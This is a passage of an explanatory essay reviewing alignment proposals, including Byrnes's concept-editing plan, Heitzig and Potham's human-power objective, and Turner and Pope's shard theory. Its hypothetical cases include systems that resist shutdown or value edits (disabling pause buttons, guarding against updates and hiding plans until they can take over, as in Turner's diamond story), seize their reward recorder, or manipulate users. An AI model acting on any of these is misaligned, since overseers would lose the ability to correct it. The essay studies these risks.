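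The proposal depends on a system learning human concepts, which seemed a lot to hope for in 2008. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky treated it as naive to think that a neural network could learn to produce winning chess moves from examples of winning and losing ones. Networks have since become superhuman at chess by training on games against themselves, though with a lot of help from search, and language models handle fuzzy human concepts far better than most people in the field expected. Sceptics usually reply that an AI can know exactly what people value without pursuing it. Supporters can agree, since the proposal is to make the system pursue what it already knows people value. Timing is a problem, though, because the designers must step in after the system has learned the concept and before it can stop them from changing its goals.

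### Becoming a moon-lover

Steven Byrnes set out a proposal of this kind in 2023, in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. By "brain-like" AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means AGI whose learning algorithms resemble those a human brain uses over a lifetime. He thinks the plan is probably irrelevant to very different kinds of AI. He has no strong reason to believe either that it would work or that it wouldn't, but he calls it the least bad plan he knows. He would count a future much better than today's world as a success, even if it fell far short of the best possible one.

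He starts with the example of a person whose most admired role model tells them that the moon is awesome. They hear this at an impressionable age, or perhaps on a psychedelic, and become a moon fan. They spend more time looking at the moon, might collect moon-themed trading cards, and might sign up if NASA wanted volunteers for a lunar mission. If a supervillain planned to blow up the moon, they would try to stop them.

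On Byrnes's account, one part of the brain (roughly, the cortex) produces thoughts, and another (roughly, the basal ganglia) gives each thought a *valence*, which is how good or bad it seems. He identifies valence with value in the reinforcement-learning sense. As a simple model, he suggests that a thought's valence is a weighted average of the valences of the concepts in it:

$$V(\text{thought}) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i$$

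Here $v_i$ is the valence of a concept and $w_i$ is its share of the thought, with the shares adding up to 1. Suppose the moon makes up half of the thought of hanging a moon poster on the wall, and nothing in the thought had any valence before. If the moon's valence rises to 10, the thought's valence rises to 5, without anyone having to teach the new fan to like posters.

The same average would make the thought of blowing up the moon attractive, because that thought also includes the moon. Byrnes suggests that the thought has two steps, first with the moon and then without it, and that the brain responds to the change, somewhat as the temporal-difference error does. A drop in value from 10 to 0 then feels bad. He isn't sure of the details, but they matter because a system that valued thoughts about flourishing without distinguishing gaining it from losing it would be useless.

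Byrnes argues that if the moon has a high enough valence for a person, their reasoning will tend to lead to plans that heavily involve the moon. He accepts that calling the moon good makes no sense, since it is neither an action nor a state of the world, but thinks that noticing this would change little. If someone tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, you can keep asking why, but the answers must eventually reach something that simply seems good or bad to you. The same applies to a person working out alone what to do with their life.

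For an AI, the programmers play the role of the admired person. They train the system until it understands the world fairly well, including what people mean by "human flourishing". They look for the internal activity that goes with that concept, for instance by checking what becomes active when someone in a video says the words. Then they edit the system's value function to give this activity a very high valence, and perhaps set the valence of everything else to zero. From then on, the system rates plans by how well they match its concept of human flourishing.

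Besides using a different concept, Byrnes's system gets a single edit, whereas Hibbard's machines would keep receiving reward from people's reactions and so would always have a reason to influence those reactions. In people, innate rewards keep changing desires. A child who loves sweets, for example, wants them less after eating too many and feeling sick. Byrnes deliberately left that process out, and he admits that the result is a very non-human sort of mind. He also doesn't claim to know what the system would do. Its concept of flourishing would be a loose bundle of associations, and it would have to reflect on what they imply together.

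The edit has to come after the system understands flourishing but before it is able and inclined to make backup copies of itself or disguise its thoughts. Byrnes suggests training for capability as usual and hoping that the understanding comes first. Isolating the system could widen the window for the edit, and so could an early stage of training in which the system only observes.

### Retargeting the search

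Byrnes mentions a loosely related idea from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, called retargeting the search. Suppose training has produced a system containing a general planner, a part that takes a description of a goal and looks for ways to reach it. If researchers could find where the planner gets its goal, they could put the system's own concept of flourishing there and leave everything else alone.

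Aiming a system at a concept it has already learned requires the system's concept to match the human one. There is some reason to expect a match for concepts, such as daytime, that summarise information found in many places. If it is bright outside your house, it is probably bright outside your office too, so one concept that covers both is useful to anything that learns about the world. Flourishing is a bit like this, because someone's health, friendships, sleep and conversation all carry overlapping information about how their life is going. But this information overlaps much less neatly than it does for daytime, and people who agree on all the facts about a life may still disagree about whether it is a good one.

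The strategy also requires a planner whose goal someone can swap, and many researchers doubt that capable systems will contain such a planner. Good planning relies on shortcuts that depend on the goal. A chess program that searches for a win has learned which positions tend to lead to wins. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, it would still know the rules, but much of what it had learned about good positions would be misleading. Swapping an adult's life goal is similarly hard to imagine, even with perfect access to their brain, because so many of their habits and hunches developed around the old goal.

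Byrnes's plan needs a system that rates thoughts by the concepts in them, but the goal doesn't have to be stored in a single place. Researchers would still have to identify one concept correctly inside a huge network and change the value the system gives it. This demands more of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, than some other uses do. For example, it would be useful for an overseer to detect that a system is thinking about pathogens while it answers a question about gardening, even if the overseer could tell nothing else. But aiming a system at a half-identified concept of flourishing may be worse than not aiming it at that concept at all.

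### The paper moon

Byrnes argues against the worry that the system would take the easy way out by changing its own beliefs, so that it became convinced that everyone was flourishing or that "flourishing" meant hydrogen. He says that changing its beliefs would take a plan, that a plan is a thought, and that the system rates thoughts by its current values. Someone who loves the moon and hears about the supervillain would not arrange to believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to their ceiling, because they would see beforehand that this plan ends with no moon.

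In the discussion under the post, a commenter objected that people often fall for "paper moons", pursuing a proxy in place of the thing they value. Some bodybuilders inject synthol to look muscular, and people who value harmony avoid even the arguments that would settle a disagreement. Someone who already takes the paper circle for the moon will also judge any correction by that mistaken standard. Giving up the paper will seem unwise to them, because it is easy to protect and the real moon is an enormous rock far out of reach.

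Byrnes replied by separating three things that could go wrong. The designers might raise the value of the wrong concept. The system might act on short-term desires in ways that work against its long-term ones. Or it might have the right long-term desires but false beliefs about how to satisfy them. He accepts that short-term desires and false beliefs cause trouble for people and could do the same for his AI. He doesn't think there is a real human analogue of designers picking the wrong concept, since a person who wants big, odd-looking arms isn't mistaken about what they want.

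That seems right, but it also shows how little the original answer covers. A system that rates plans by its current values protects whatever values its designers installed. If they installed a concept that counts people smiling through pain as flourishing, the system has as much reason to resist losing it as it would a better concept.

### Finding the right activity

Activity that appears when someone in a video says "human flourishing" might represent flourishing, a person saying those words, or a person saying them in a video. Byrnes calls this a fair objection. He would want researchers to check when the pattern is active and what it connects to before anyone edited its value. He adds that the system must distinguish the real world from videos, or it could pursue flourishing in videos instead. Learning that distinction might require some training in a robot body.

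The HappyFaces image datasets, from 2022, isolate the problem in miniature. Every picture shows a face that is either smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled pictures, the face and the word always agree. A classifier can therefore get a perfect score by reading the word and ignoring the face:

| Picture | Label | Judging by the face | Judging by the word |
|---|---|---|---|
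| Smiling, "HAPPY" | Happy | Happy | Happy |
| Not smiling, "SAD" | Sad | Sad | Sad |
| Smiling, "SAD" | None | Happy | Sad |
| Not smiling, "HAPPY" | None | Sad | Happy |

The task also comes with unlabelled pictures of all four kinds. A successful algorithm should use them to detect that the labels fit two different features, learn a classifier for each, and ask a person about one of the mixed pictures. One answer is enough to determine which feature the person meant.

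The equivalent of a mixed picture for a concept inside a network would be a bored lecturer saying "human flourishing", or a film of a good life in which nobody uses the phrase. If the candidate activity appears for the lecturer but not for the film, it is the wrong one. It is encouraging that the "happy" vector Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude can respond to good news that doesn't contain the word "happy". But HappyFaces has only two features to separate, and its makers knew both in advance. With flourishing, researchers would have to think of each alternative before they could test for it.

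The concept of what raters would call happy is an especially hard alternative to rule out, because it fits the labels better than happiness itself does. Suppose raters label 1,000 short clips of people as happy or unhappy, and mistake politeness for joy in 50 of them. The concept of happiness agrees with 950 of the labels, while "what a rater would call happy after watching for fifteen seconds" agrees with all 1,000. A system that understands people well will have learned both concepts. This weakens the argument that a few labels are enough to pick out the intended concept, since the more the system knows about its raters, the better it can explain their mistakes. Researchers could correct for this only where they know the raters were wrong.

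A designer could also turn the concept into a reward and leave the value function alone. People would label videos second by second, marking where they saw someone flourishing, and a small added network would learn to predict those labels from the system's internal activity. The system would then get reward in proportion to how strongly each of its thoughts activated that network. Nobody would need to know how the system stores its values. But the system would be optimising against a learned classifier, which the designer had hoped to avoid by using an existing concept.

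Rewarding a system for its own internal activity may even be worse than using an ordinary classifier. In Rocamonde and colleagues' experiments, the reward came from CLIP, a separate model that did not change as the humanoid was trained. If the reward comes from activity inside the system being trained, training can also change what that activity represents. Reading the activity from a frozen copy would prevent this, but the system could still learn to produce any thought or text that raised the reading. A happy character in a story is enough to raise the activity of Claude's "happy" vector, so a companion program rewarded this way might score well by telling its lonely user cheerful stories.

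### Recharging the battery

If everything except flourishing has a valence of zero, so does the thought of recharging its battery, and the system might let it run down. Byrnes says an omniscient agent could avoid this by thinking of recharging as a way to help people flourish later, which would appeal to it because the thought includes flourishing. Real agents can't trace every useful step back to its purpose each time, so they need to store some value for the steps themselves.

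Byrnes thinks the brain does this automatically. If keeping a to-do list leads to something with a high valence, the list gets some valence of its own after a few repetitions. This is instrumental value learning, as in the three-step evening. So in his modified plan, the programmers let all the old valences fade gradually after the edit, while the system builds up new ones for whatever turns out to serve flourishing.

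The system then values flourishing along with many instrumental goals, such as recharging. Its code doesn't distinguish between the two kinds and treats both as concepts with positive valence. Byrnes says the system might reflect on what it cares about and choose the instrumental goals at people's expense, or it might not.

He expects flourishing to remain what the system values most when it reflects, because a step that gets its valence from something else should end up with less of it than the thing it leads to. The three-step evening fits this, with values of 8.1 for the invitation and 10 for the joke. But a step that leads to many good things can end up with more valence than any one of them. Suppose that one charge of the battery makes ten acts of help possible, one after another, each with a reward of 10. Under the temporal-difference rule with a discount of 0.9, the charge ends up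 with a value of about 59, while the last act of help has a value of 10. These values are sensible as predictions, but they are less reassuring if the system later uses them to judge what it values most, because electricity, money and control over other systems are all useful for many things.

Byrnes mainly hopes that the system keeps some regard for flourishing, even if other values outweigh it. How much that would help people depends on how many resources it takes to look after them, compared with everything else the system has come to value.

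He has since become more pessimistic. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he says that plans of this type have severe problems that may or may not be solvable. He worries most that the designers install a desire once, but the system then keeps learning and meeting new situations, in some of which the concept may no longer have a clear meaning. He is also uneasy that the system's motivation would be unlike that of any agent that has ever existed. He thinks his other approach, a reward function modelled on human social instincts, also has severe problems, but it is the one he now works on. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he describes himself as "much more pessimistic" about installing desires directly.

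### Happiness, flourishing or power

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes thinks that he could install certain things as a goal if they are simple, concrete or quick to check, or if they concern people's feelings. Happiness, in the sense of pleasure, is a feeling, so it might be among the easier targets, but he expects it to go badly as the only goal. A system that wanted only for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Such a system would have the concept its designers aimed for, so the error would be in their choice of concept.

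Byrnes picked flourishing for the 2023 plan mainly as an example. A popular alternative on alignment forums is coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. Byrnes objects that he has no idea what that would look like. He could say something about whether people in a described future were flourishing, but not whether that future matched humanity's extrapolated wishes. The things in his mind most similar to coherent extrapolated volition are philosophical blog posts and thought experiments.

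Another option is for the system to value being helpful and open to correction, but researchers would have trouble finding that concept in the system. Videos show plenty of other people flourishing, but to find the activity for "I am being sincerely helpful", researchers would need examples of the system itself being sincerely helpful. They couldn't identify these from its behaviour, which would look the same if it were only pretending.

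Flourishing also has problems as a target. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI developers to make it an explicit technical goal, using methods such as training data and evaluations. They say researchers usually take flourishing to include physical and mental health, satisfaction with life, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. The mix varies with culture and personal circumstances. They warn that a system built to promote flourishing can turn paternalistic if it pushes everyone toward a narrow set of values in the name of kindness, and they want users and communities to decide what it should pursue. Editing one concept into one system leaves little room for that. Byrnes concedes that a system built according to his own plan might try to stop people who wanted to change themselves so much that they no longer matched its idea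 of a human.

One of Hibbard's later defenders splits the old dispute into whether a machine could learn a robust concept of happiness from faces, voices and body language, and whether happiness is what people want it to pursue. Yudkowsky's example of molecular smileys suggests a machine that fails to learn the concept. The defender thinks deep learning has made that failure look less certain, but doesn't think Hibbard's own method would have worked. Happiness might be a suitable target if it includes satisfaction, curiosity and self-fulfilment, but the defender would rather aim at *empowerment*, people's ability to reach whatever goals they turn out to have.

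Agents with very different goals tend to want the same things first, such as survival, resources and freedom to act, which is why people worry about AI systems seeking power. The same tendency supports building a system that gives people power. If power serves almost any goal, more of it should help people whatever their goals are, and the system doesn't have to know what those are. Such a system would also try to keep people alive, because death removes all their options. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* goes further and derives much of what people value, even fun, from empowerment, except for sexual attraction and the related mechanisms of love and altruism.

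Those are large exceptions if the goal is happiness. The argument also shows only that power is useful for reaching goals, not what people would do with it, and a lonely person with many options may stay lonely.

### A formula for human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) turns the idea into an objective that a robot could calculate. The robot uses its world model to work out what each person could bring about, so nobody has to look for a concept of power inside a network by interpreting its internal activity. It considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, each one an event that either happens or doesn't. It forms no beliefs about what people actually want, because preferences change and behaviour doesn't reveal them reliably.

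For each possible goal $g$, the robot estimates $V_h(s,g)$, the probability that person $h$ would achieve it from situation $s$ if they tried. The estimate allows for the person's habits and mistakes, and for what other people are likely to do. The person's power, in bits, is

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than gambles. With $\zeta = 2$, the value used in the experiment, some simple cases come out like this:

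| The person's situation | Sum | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Can choose any of eight outcomes for certain | 8 | 3 bits |
| Can choose either of two outcomes for certain | 2 | 1 bit |
| Can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes | 1 | 0 bits |
| Gets one of four outcomes at random, whatever they do | 0.25 | −2 bits |

The robot then combines everyone's power into a single number:

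$$U(s) = -\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h(s)}\Big)^{\eta}$$

With $\xi = 1$, a person's last real choice gets special protection. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away one person's choice and gives the other a million options, the sum is slightly more than 1, so $U$ falls. It would fall however many options the second person gained. The exponent $\eta$, slightly above 1, discourages the robot from trading people's power now against their power later.

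Finally, the robot adds up $U$ over time, with a discount, and prefers actions with a higher expected total, though it doesn't always take the best one. In the experiment, an action whose expected total was twice as far below zero as another's was 32 times less likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham chose this softer rule partly because their formula may omit aspects of power that matter, and they cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work on what happens to features that a proxy leaves out.

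In a small grid-world test of the objective, a person wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door that they couldn't open. The robot had no information about the green square and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is good evidence that the objective can produce help without any guess about what the person wants. But the world contained only one person and every goal was a location, so the result is weak evidence about more complex settings.

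In theory, the same objective has some appealing consequences. The robot would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, because waiting keeps the person's choice open and reduces their mistakes. It would also avoid offering too many options, since people choose badly from long menus. If $\beta$ measures how reliably a person picks what they want, the best number of options is about $(e^{\beta} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$, which is 19 for $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$. But this person would pick what they wanted only about 53% of the time from 19 options, compared with 83% from five. The longer menu still scores higher, at 2.4 bits against 1.8. Some people may prefer the shorter menu, and a higher $\zeta$ would lower the best number of options.

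Heitzig and Potham also list less attractive consequences. The robot might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it can understand. It might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. It would often disable a button that destroyed it, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone, and it might disable the pause button as well if it considered itself helpful enough. They aren't sure all of this is undesirable, since the robot would do it only where it increased people's total power. But the robot would be relying on its own estimates of that total, and the pause button exists in case those estimates are wrong.

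Byrnes raises a more general objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), which is that people's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence, and it is very hard to draw a principled line between counsel and manipulation. Heitzig and Potham's formula avoids part of this problem. It covers all the goals a person might have, so the robot gets no direct reward for changing the person's actual goal, but it gets no penalty either. If the robot talked someone out of wanting children, that person's power would stay the same as long as they could still have children.

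The formula also counts every possible goal equally. Suppose a companion program's user can reliably do eight things with an evening, one of which is seeing a friend. The user then has 3 bits of power. If the friendship lapses and the program adds two games, the user has nine options, and the total rises to 3.17 bits. Heitzig and Potham could answer that a friend makes many other goals possible, and that a good list would include them. The result would then depend on how finely someone divides an evening with a friend compared with an evening of games.

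## The case for values that grow out of the steps leading to reward

Byrnes wanted to install a concept of flourishing in a system that already understood it, and Heitzig and Potham wanted to give a robot a formula. Children, by contrast, come to care about their friends through years of small rewards and disappointments, usually without anyone defining friendship for them. Two alignment researchers, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, think designers should take a similar approach with AI. To make a companion program care about its users' happiness, they think a designer should reward it in many different situations, so that it comes to value whatever reliably led to the reward, rather than give it a picture of happiness to match.

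Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about what a system would do if it pursued whatever its reward classifier scored highly. Turner doubts that training usually produces such a system, so he doesn't look for a reward that would be safe to maximise. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a sympathetic but critical appraisal from 2023, compares reward to a sculptor's chisel, which shapes the statue but doesn't have to look like it.

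### What reward does to an agent

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce *reward optimisers*, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, a reward optimiser would choose the reward for eating pizza over the pizza.

Suppose you go out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers reward in your brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "it would be fun to see my friends" or "the pizza shop is nearby", so they come more easily next time. If you weren't thinking about reward, credit assignment doesn't strengthen any thoughts about reward. But someone who kept thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be might become a little more of a reward optimiser each time.

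Turner also imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot later learns that the button changes how it thinks. Turner sees no reason for the robot to start pressing the button itself, because training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish, and pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor.

The simplest algorithm covered by the argument is REINFORCE. It is a *policy-gradient* method, which means that it directly adjusts how likely the agent is to take each action. After the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the update is

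$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the agent's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A positive reward makes the action more likely, and a larger reward makes a larger change. This works even if the agent doesn't represent $R$ at all.

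Suppose a companion program spends half its evenings telling a joke, for a reward of 10, and half keeping quiet, for 0. Once in a billion evenings it seizes the device that records its reward and enters 1,000. If the program stores one adjustable preference for each option, the average push on a preference is the option's probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average reward:

| Option | Reward | Probability | Average push |
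|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a joke | 10 | One half | +2.5 |
| Keep quiet | 0 | One half | −2.5 |
| Seize the recorder | 1,000 | One in a billion | +0.000001 |

Even the tiny push in the last row comes entirely from the rare evenings when the program tries seizing something. At those odds, the chance that it does so even once in a million evenings is about one in 1,000. If it never does, it finishes training having learned to value jokes, with no experience of seizing anything.

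Some algorithms are proven to eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner replies that the conditions for these proofs don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If they did hold, your own learning could make you cross the world for a drug you had never tried.

A more common objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly don't pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanied it, so a system that pursues laughter can do as well in training as one that pursues happiness. This weakens the prediction that the system will pursue reward, but it doesn't assure designers that the system will pursue happiness.

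In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with a world model. They include REINFORCE and PPO, which developers have often used to train language models on raters' preferences. He thinks the main lessons carry over to other methods but accepts that the choice of algorithm could matter. AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition maximises expected reward, would seize the recorder. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* gives the more practical example of MuZero, a game-playing system that appears to search for actions it predicts will have high value. The argument is therefore weaker for systems that plan, including the brain-like ones that concern Byrnes.

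### From a friend's smile to a friendship

Pope and Turner's account of how people get their values is called *shard theory*. A shard is a set of learned computations that become active in certain situations and influence decisions because they led to reward in the past. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), said the theory focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

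*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner then worked, uses a friend's smile as its main example. You tell a joke, your friend smiles, and the smile triggers reward. The crude circuits that release the reward might respond to something as simple as the shape of a smile, but they don't represent this friend or friendship.

Credit assignment then determines what to strengthen. *Shard Theory*, an overview from 2022, suggests that the brain might use a rule as crude as strengthening whatever was active in the last 30 seconds but not immediately before that. This rule would cover the joke, but also scratching your ear. Scratching your ear doesn't reliably lead to smiles, so over many evenings it gains little strength and becomes at most a tic. The decision to visit came hours earlier, so it falls outside the 30 seconds. It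 can gain strength later, once you have learned to expect something good when you arrive at your friend's door, much as the invitation gained value in the three-step evening.

The strengthened thoughts are about your friend, and your brain already has a rich concept of that person, so the thoughts can carry over to situations where nobody has smiled yet, such as ringing your friend when they are ill. As you get better at predicting the future, these thoughts start to affect your plans too. You might turn down a job in another city because you expect you would see your friend less. It then makes sense to say that you value the friendship, although the original reward was for a smile.

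People also protect values they have learned in this way. The overview gives the example of someone who turns down a prestigious law school because they expect it to make them more selfish. Many people also avoid heroin, even though they know it would activate their reward circuits enormously, because they can see what it would do to everything else they care about. These choices would be hard to explain if people simply pursued reward.

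John Stuart Mill noticed a similar change in *Utilitarianism* (1863). People first want money for what it buys, but many come to want it for itself, sometimes more than they want to spend it. He thought people could likewise come to love virtue for its own sake after first valuing it for the pleasure it brings or the pain it prevents. Because Mill held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, he said that money and virtue had become parts of these people's happiness. He was glad of this, since life would otherwise offer few sources of happiness. But whether it is good for a means to become an end depends on the means, since, as Mill observed, the love of money, power or fame can make a person harmful to others, whereas the love of virtue makes them a blessing.

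### Valuing a step and knowing why it works

Learning the steps that cause happiness could mean two things. The system could store value on the steps, as the agent in the three-step evening stored 8.1 on the invitation. Or it could have a *causal model*, which represents why the steps work. In this example, the invitation brings the friend over, the talk creates an opening for the joke, and the joke makes the friend laugh.

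The two agents behave differently when the friend moves abroad. Suppose each could instead spend the evening with a book, which has a value of 2. The agent that relies on stored value keeps sending invitations, and each failure halves their value, from 8.1 to 4.05, then 2.03, then 1.01. It chooses the book only after three failed invitations. If its developers have stopped training it, the value stays at 8.1 and it never stops inviting. Once the agent with a causal model learns that the friend has moved, it can work out that an invitation won't lead to laughter and telephone instead.

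So far the causal model looks better, but it is also better at finding shortcuts:

| What changes | Stored value, training over | Stored value, still training | Causal model, aimed at laughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend moves abroad | Keeps inviting | Stops after three wasted invitations | Telephones |
| The friend tires of jokes | Keeps joking | Gradually stops | Looks for something else that gets a laugh |
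| The agent acquires laughing gas | Ignores it | Ignores it unless it happens to try it | Uses the gas |

If friendship and conversation are part of a good life, the stored values preserve something in the last row that the causal model discards. A causal model also doesn't determine what an agent wants, since a comedian and a con artist could share the same understanding of what makes people laugh and use it for different ends.

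Researchers can make the idea of doing something for the sake of something else more precise. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, ask what would happen if a different action were certain to bring about the same outcome. Take an agent that chooses action $a$ over an alternative $a'$. To a first approximation, it intends the outcome $o$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a',\ o \text{ guaranteed}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

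where $U$ is the agent's utility. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. If he could get the money without the fire, he wouldn't light it, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

The definition of intention covers means as well as ends. To fetch coffee, a robot has to get beans, work the espresso machine and keep people from switching it off. If any of these were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip that step, so under the definition it intends all of them. Ward and colleagues prove that their definition corresponds to an earlier formal account of instrumental goals.

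The definition can also show when a means has become an end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the friend's laughter is worth 10 to the agent, an evening with a book is worth 2, and the effort of inviting the friend subtracts 1. Inviting the friend gives 9. If the laughter were guaranteed anyway, staying in with the book would give 12, so the agent wouldn't invite anyone, which shows that it valued the company only as a means.

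Now suppose the agent has come to enjoy the company itself, at a value of 5. Inviting now gives 14, which is better than staying in with the laughter guaranteed, so the laughter is no longer the only reason for inviting. In such cases, Ward and colleagues look for a smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good. Here the set contains both laughter and company, which together would make staying in worth 17. Mill's miser would also fail the first test, since he would go on saving even if he were guaranteed everything his money could buy.

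But this test can't always distinguish love from habit by behaviour alone. An agent with stored values and no further training would keep inviting its friend no matter what anyone guaranteed. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural definition matches the one based on an agent's beliefs and utility if the agent is *robustly optimal*, which roughly means that it adapts as well as possible when circumstances change. An agent that acts from habit doesn't adapt this way, so the result doesn't apply to it.

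Another of their examples shows why a designer needs to train a system in varied situations. A recommender system gets a reward if the user watches what it shows. It can either match the user's taste or show something addictive. Both strategies earn full reward with users who are tempted by addictive content, but the second earns nothing with users who aren't. If training includes no users of the latter kind, the rewards can't favour matching the user's taste.

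### Growing a system that values diamonds

In October 2022 Turner worked through how someone might grow a particular value in an AI from start to finish. He chose diamonds because a diamond is much easier to define than a good life. The story counts as a success if the AI makes a lot of diamonds, even if it kills everyone. He made up many of the details and didn't present the story as a forecast.

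The system first learns about the world by predicting text, images and other data, and by imitating people doing tasks in simulations. The data include more diamonds than usual, sometimes with people walking toward them. The designers hope the system forms a humanlike concept of a diamond before it receives any reward.

Next, the designers put it in a robot and reward it for approaching diamonds. They also replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalise the robot for approaching those. This would discourage a habit of approaching shiny things without discouraging a habit of approaching diamonds. This training has to happen early, because a system that already understood its training might care about shiny things and avoid them only to stop the designers from changing its values.

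The tasks then get harder, and the system has to solve a maze or win a game of chess to reach a diamond. It picks up skills and some side interests, but every reward involves diamonds, so the diamond shard grows most. The designers also have it choose between two certain diamonds and a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average. It gets a positive reward for taking the gamble and a negative one for taking the certain diamonds. This teaches it to care about the number of diamonds, though Turner notes that it may also teach it to care somewhat about reward.

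Eventually the system understands its own training well enough to see that further updates could weaken its interest in diamonds, which would lead it to make fewer of them. It therefore guards against those updates and hides its plans until it is strong enough to take over. By now it also values power for itself, because power was useful in so many tasks. Mill's love of money develops in the same way, but a love of power is more dangerous. Finally, the shards settle into a single stable set of goals in which diamonds matter most.

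Turner thinks it would be extremely hard to train a system that, after reflection, cares only about one familiar quantity, because training strengthens many things that accompany reward. He therefore didn't try to produce a pure diamond maximiser. An AI that wants diamonds among other things can still make an enormous number of them. It also doesn't need an exact definition of a diamond, since its concept of one leads it toward typical diamonds. He thinks the equivalent for people would be an AI that really helps them while also having other goals.

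Designers who train an AI to pursue happiness instead of diamonds would need an equivalent of the sapphires, perhaps an employee laughing politely at the boss's joke or a sedated patient smiling. They often couldn't be sure whether the employee was happy, whereas a gemmologist can check a stone. Turner thinks the method can still work with a few mistaken rewards, which would slightly strengthen some unintended habits. That is plausible if the mistakes are random, but not if raters regularly mistake politeness for happiness.

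Turner admits that switching from human values to diamonds simplifies the problem in ways that matter. He also leaves some problems open for diamonds. For example, the system might start out as a robot that likes being near diamonds, then discover that it is a program running on a server farm. It might then be unclear what being near a diamond would mean to it.

### Valuing the wrong things

In August 2022 Turner asked other researchers what would go wrong if someone rewarded an AI whenever it made them smile. He thought something probably would, but he didn't share the usual expectation that the AI would paralyse people's faces into smiles, because that would require one value, literally making people smile, to dominate all the others. He expected the AI to have many values, each active in different situations. He was 80% confident that it would be very hard to train an agent that, on reflection,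 maximised only familiar quantities such as the number of happy people. A trained agent might also value stranger things, such as how often it has to look at a cube in a blue room.

This makes Yudkowsky's smiley faces less likely, but it doesn't make happy people much more likely.

One commenter argued that the wrong values are likely to persist. The system has to start earning reward before it understands where the reward comes from, so its first habits will be aimed at steps that come before the true source. If one of these habits already earns about 90% of the available reward, a new habit that tracks the true source can earn only about 1.1 times as much. An agent that is slow to replace familiar habits may never switch. In the smile case, it might settle on something that usually comes before a smile, such as showing the person anything new.

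The overview *Shard Theory* replies that concern for people doesn't have to be the system's strongest value. Many things accompany reward, and the system comes to value each of them to some degree, so designers only need people's welfare to be one of them. As the system became smarter, it could then give people's interests some weight when it compromised between its values. Byrnes relied on a similar hope for his plan, and both have the same weakness, because the system might need the land and energy that people live on to pursue its other values.

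### Many values or few

A system might not keep a large collection of values. Another commenter in the smile discussion argued that training favours compact solutions, and that a general planner with a few simple goals is more compact than many separate habits. Others replied that a single rule for choosing a goal to suit each situation can also be compact. Turner added that stored habits save the time it would take to plan everything from scratch.

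A system could also lose values because they are no longer useful. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* considers a system that has become good at planning toward a few outcomes closely linked to reward. It might unlearn its older habits because they now get in the way. Small differences in the few remaining goals could then have enormous effects on its behavior, which would bring back much of the original worry about a single fixed target.

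Shard theory's supporters also expect some consolidation. In the overview, shards that can plan bypass simpler ones that they conflict with, then negotiate among themselves. If the negotiation works perfectly, the system acts much as if it were maximising a blend of their goals. Turner's diamond story ends similarly. So the disagreement is less about whether values will consolidate than about which will survive. A companion program's reflex to comfort a crying user might be one of its best qualities, but on this account a shard that plans how to win the user's approval could bypass it.

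A critic in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* (2026), a discussion of agents that write out their reasoning, thinks shard theory describes current language models fairly well and fits animals better than adult humans. But the critic thinks the theory's assumptions will fail as systems become more intelligent and reflect more. By default, the critic expects future systems to maximise some goal or collection of goals, or to start treating reward as their target. The critic offers reasons for this but no experiment. The concession that the theory works for today's models is substantial, but it doesn't help much if later systems matter most.

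### Coming to value reward

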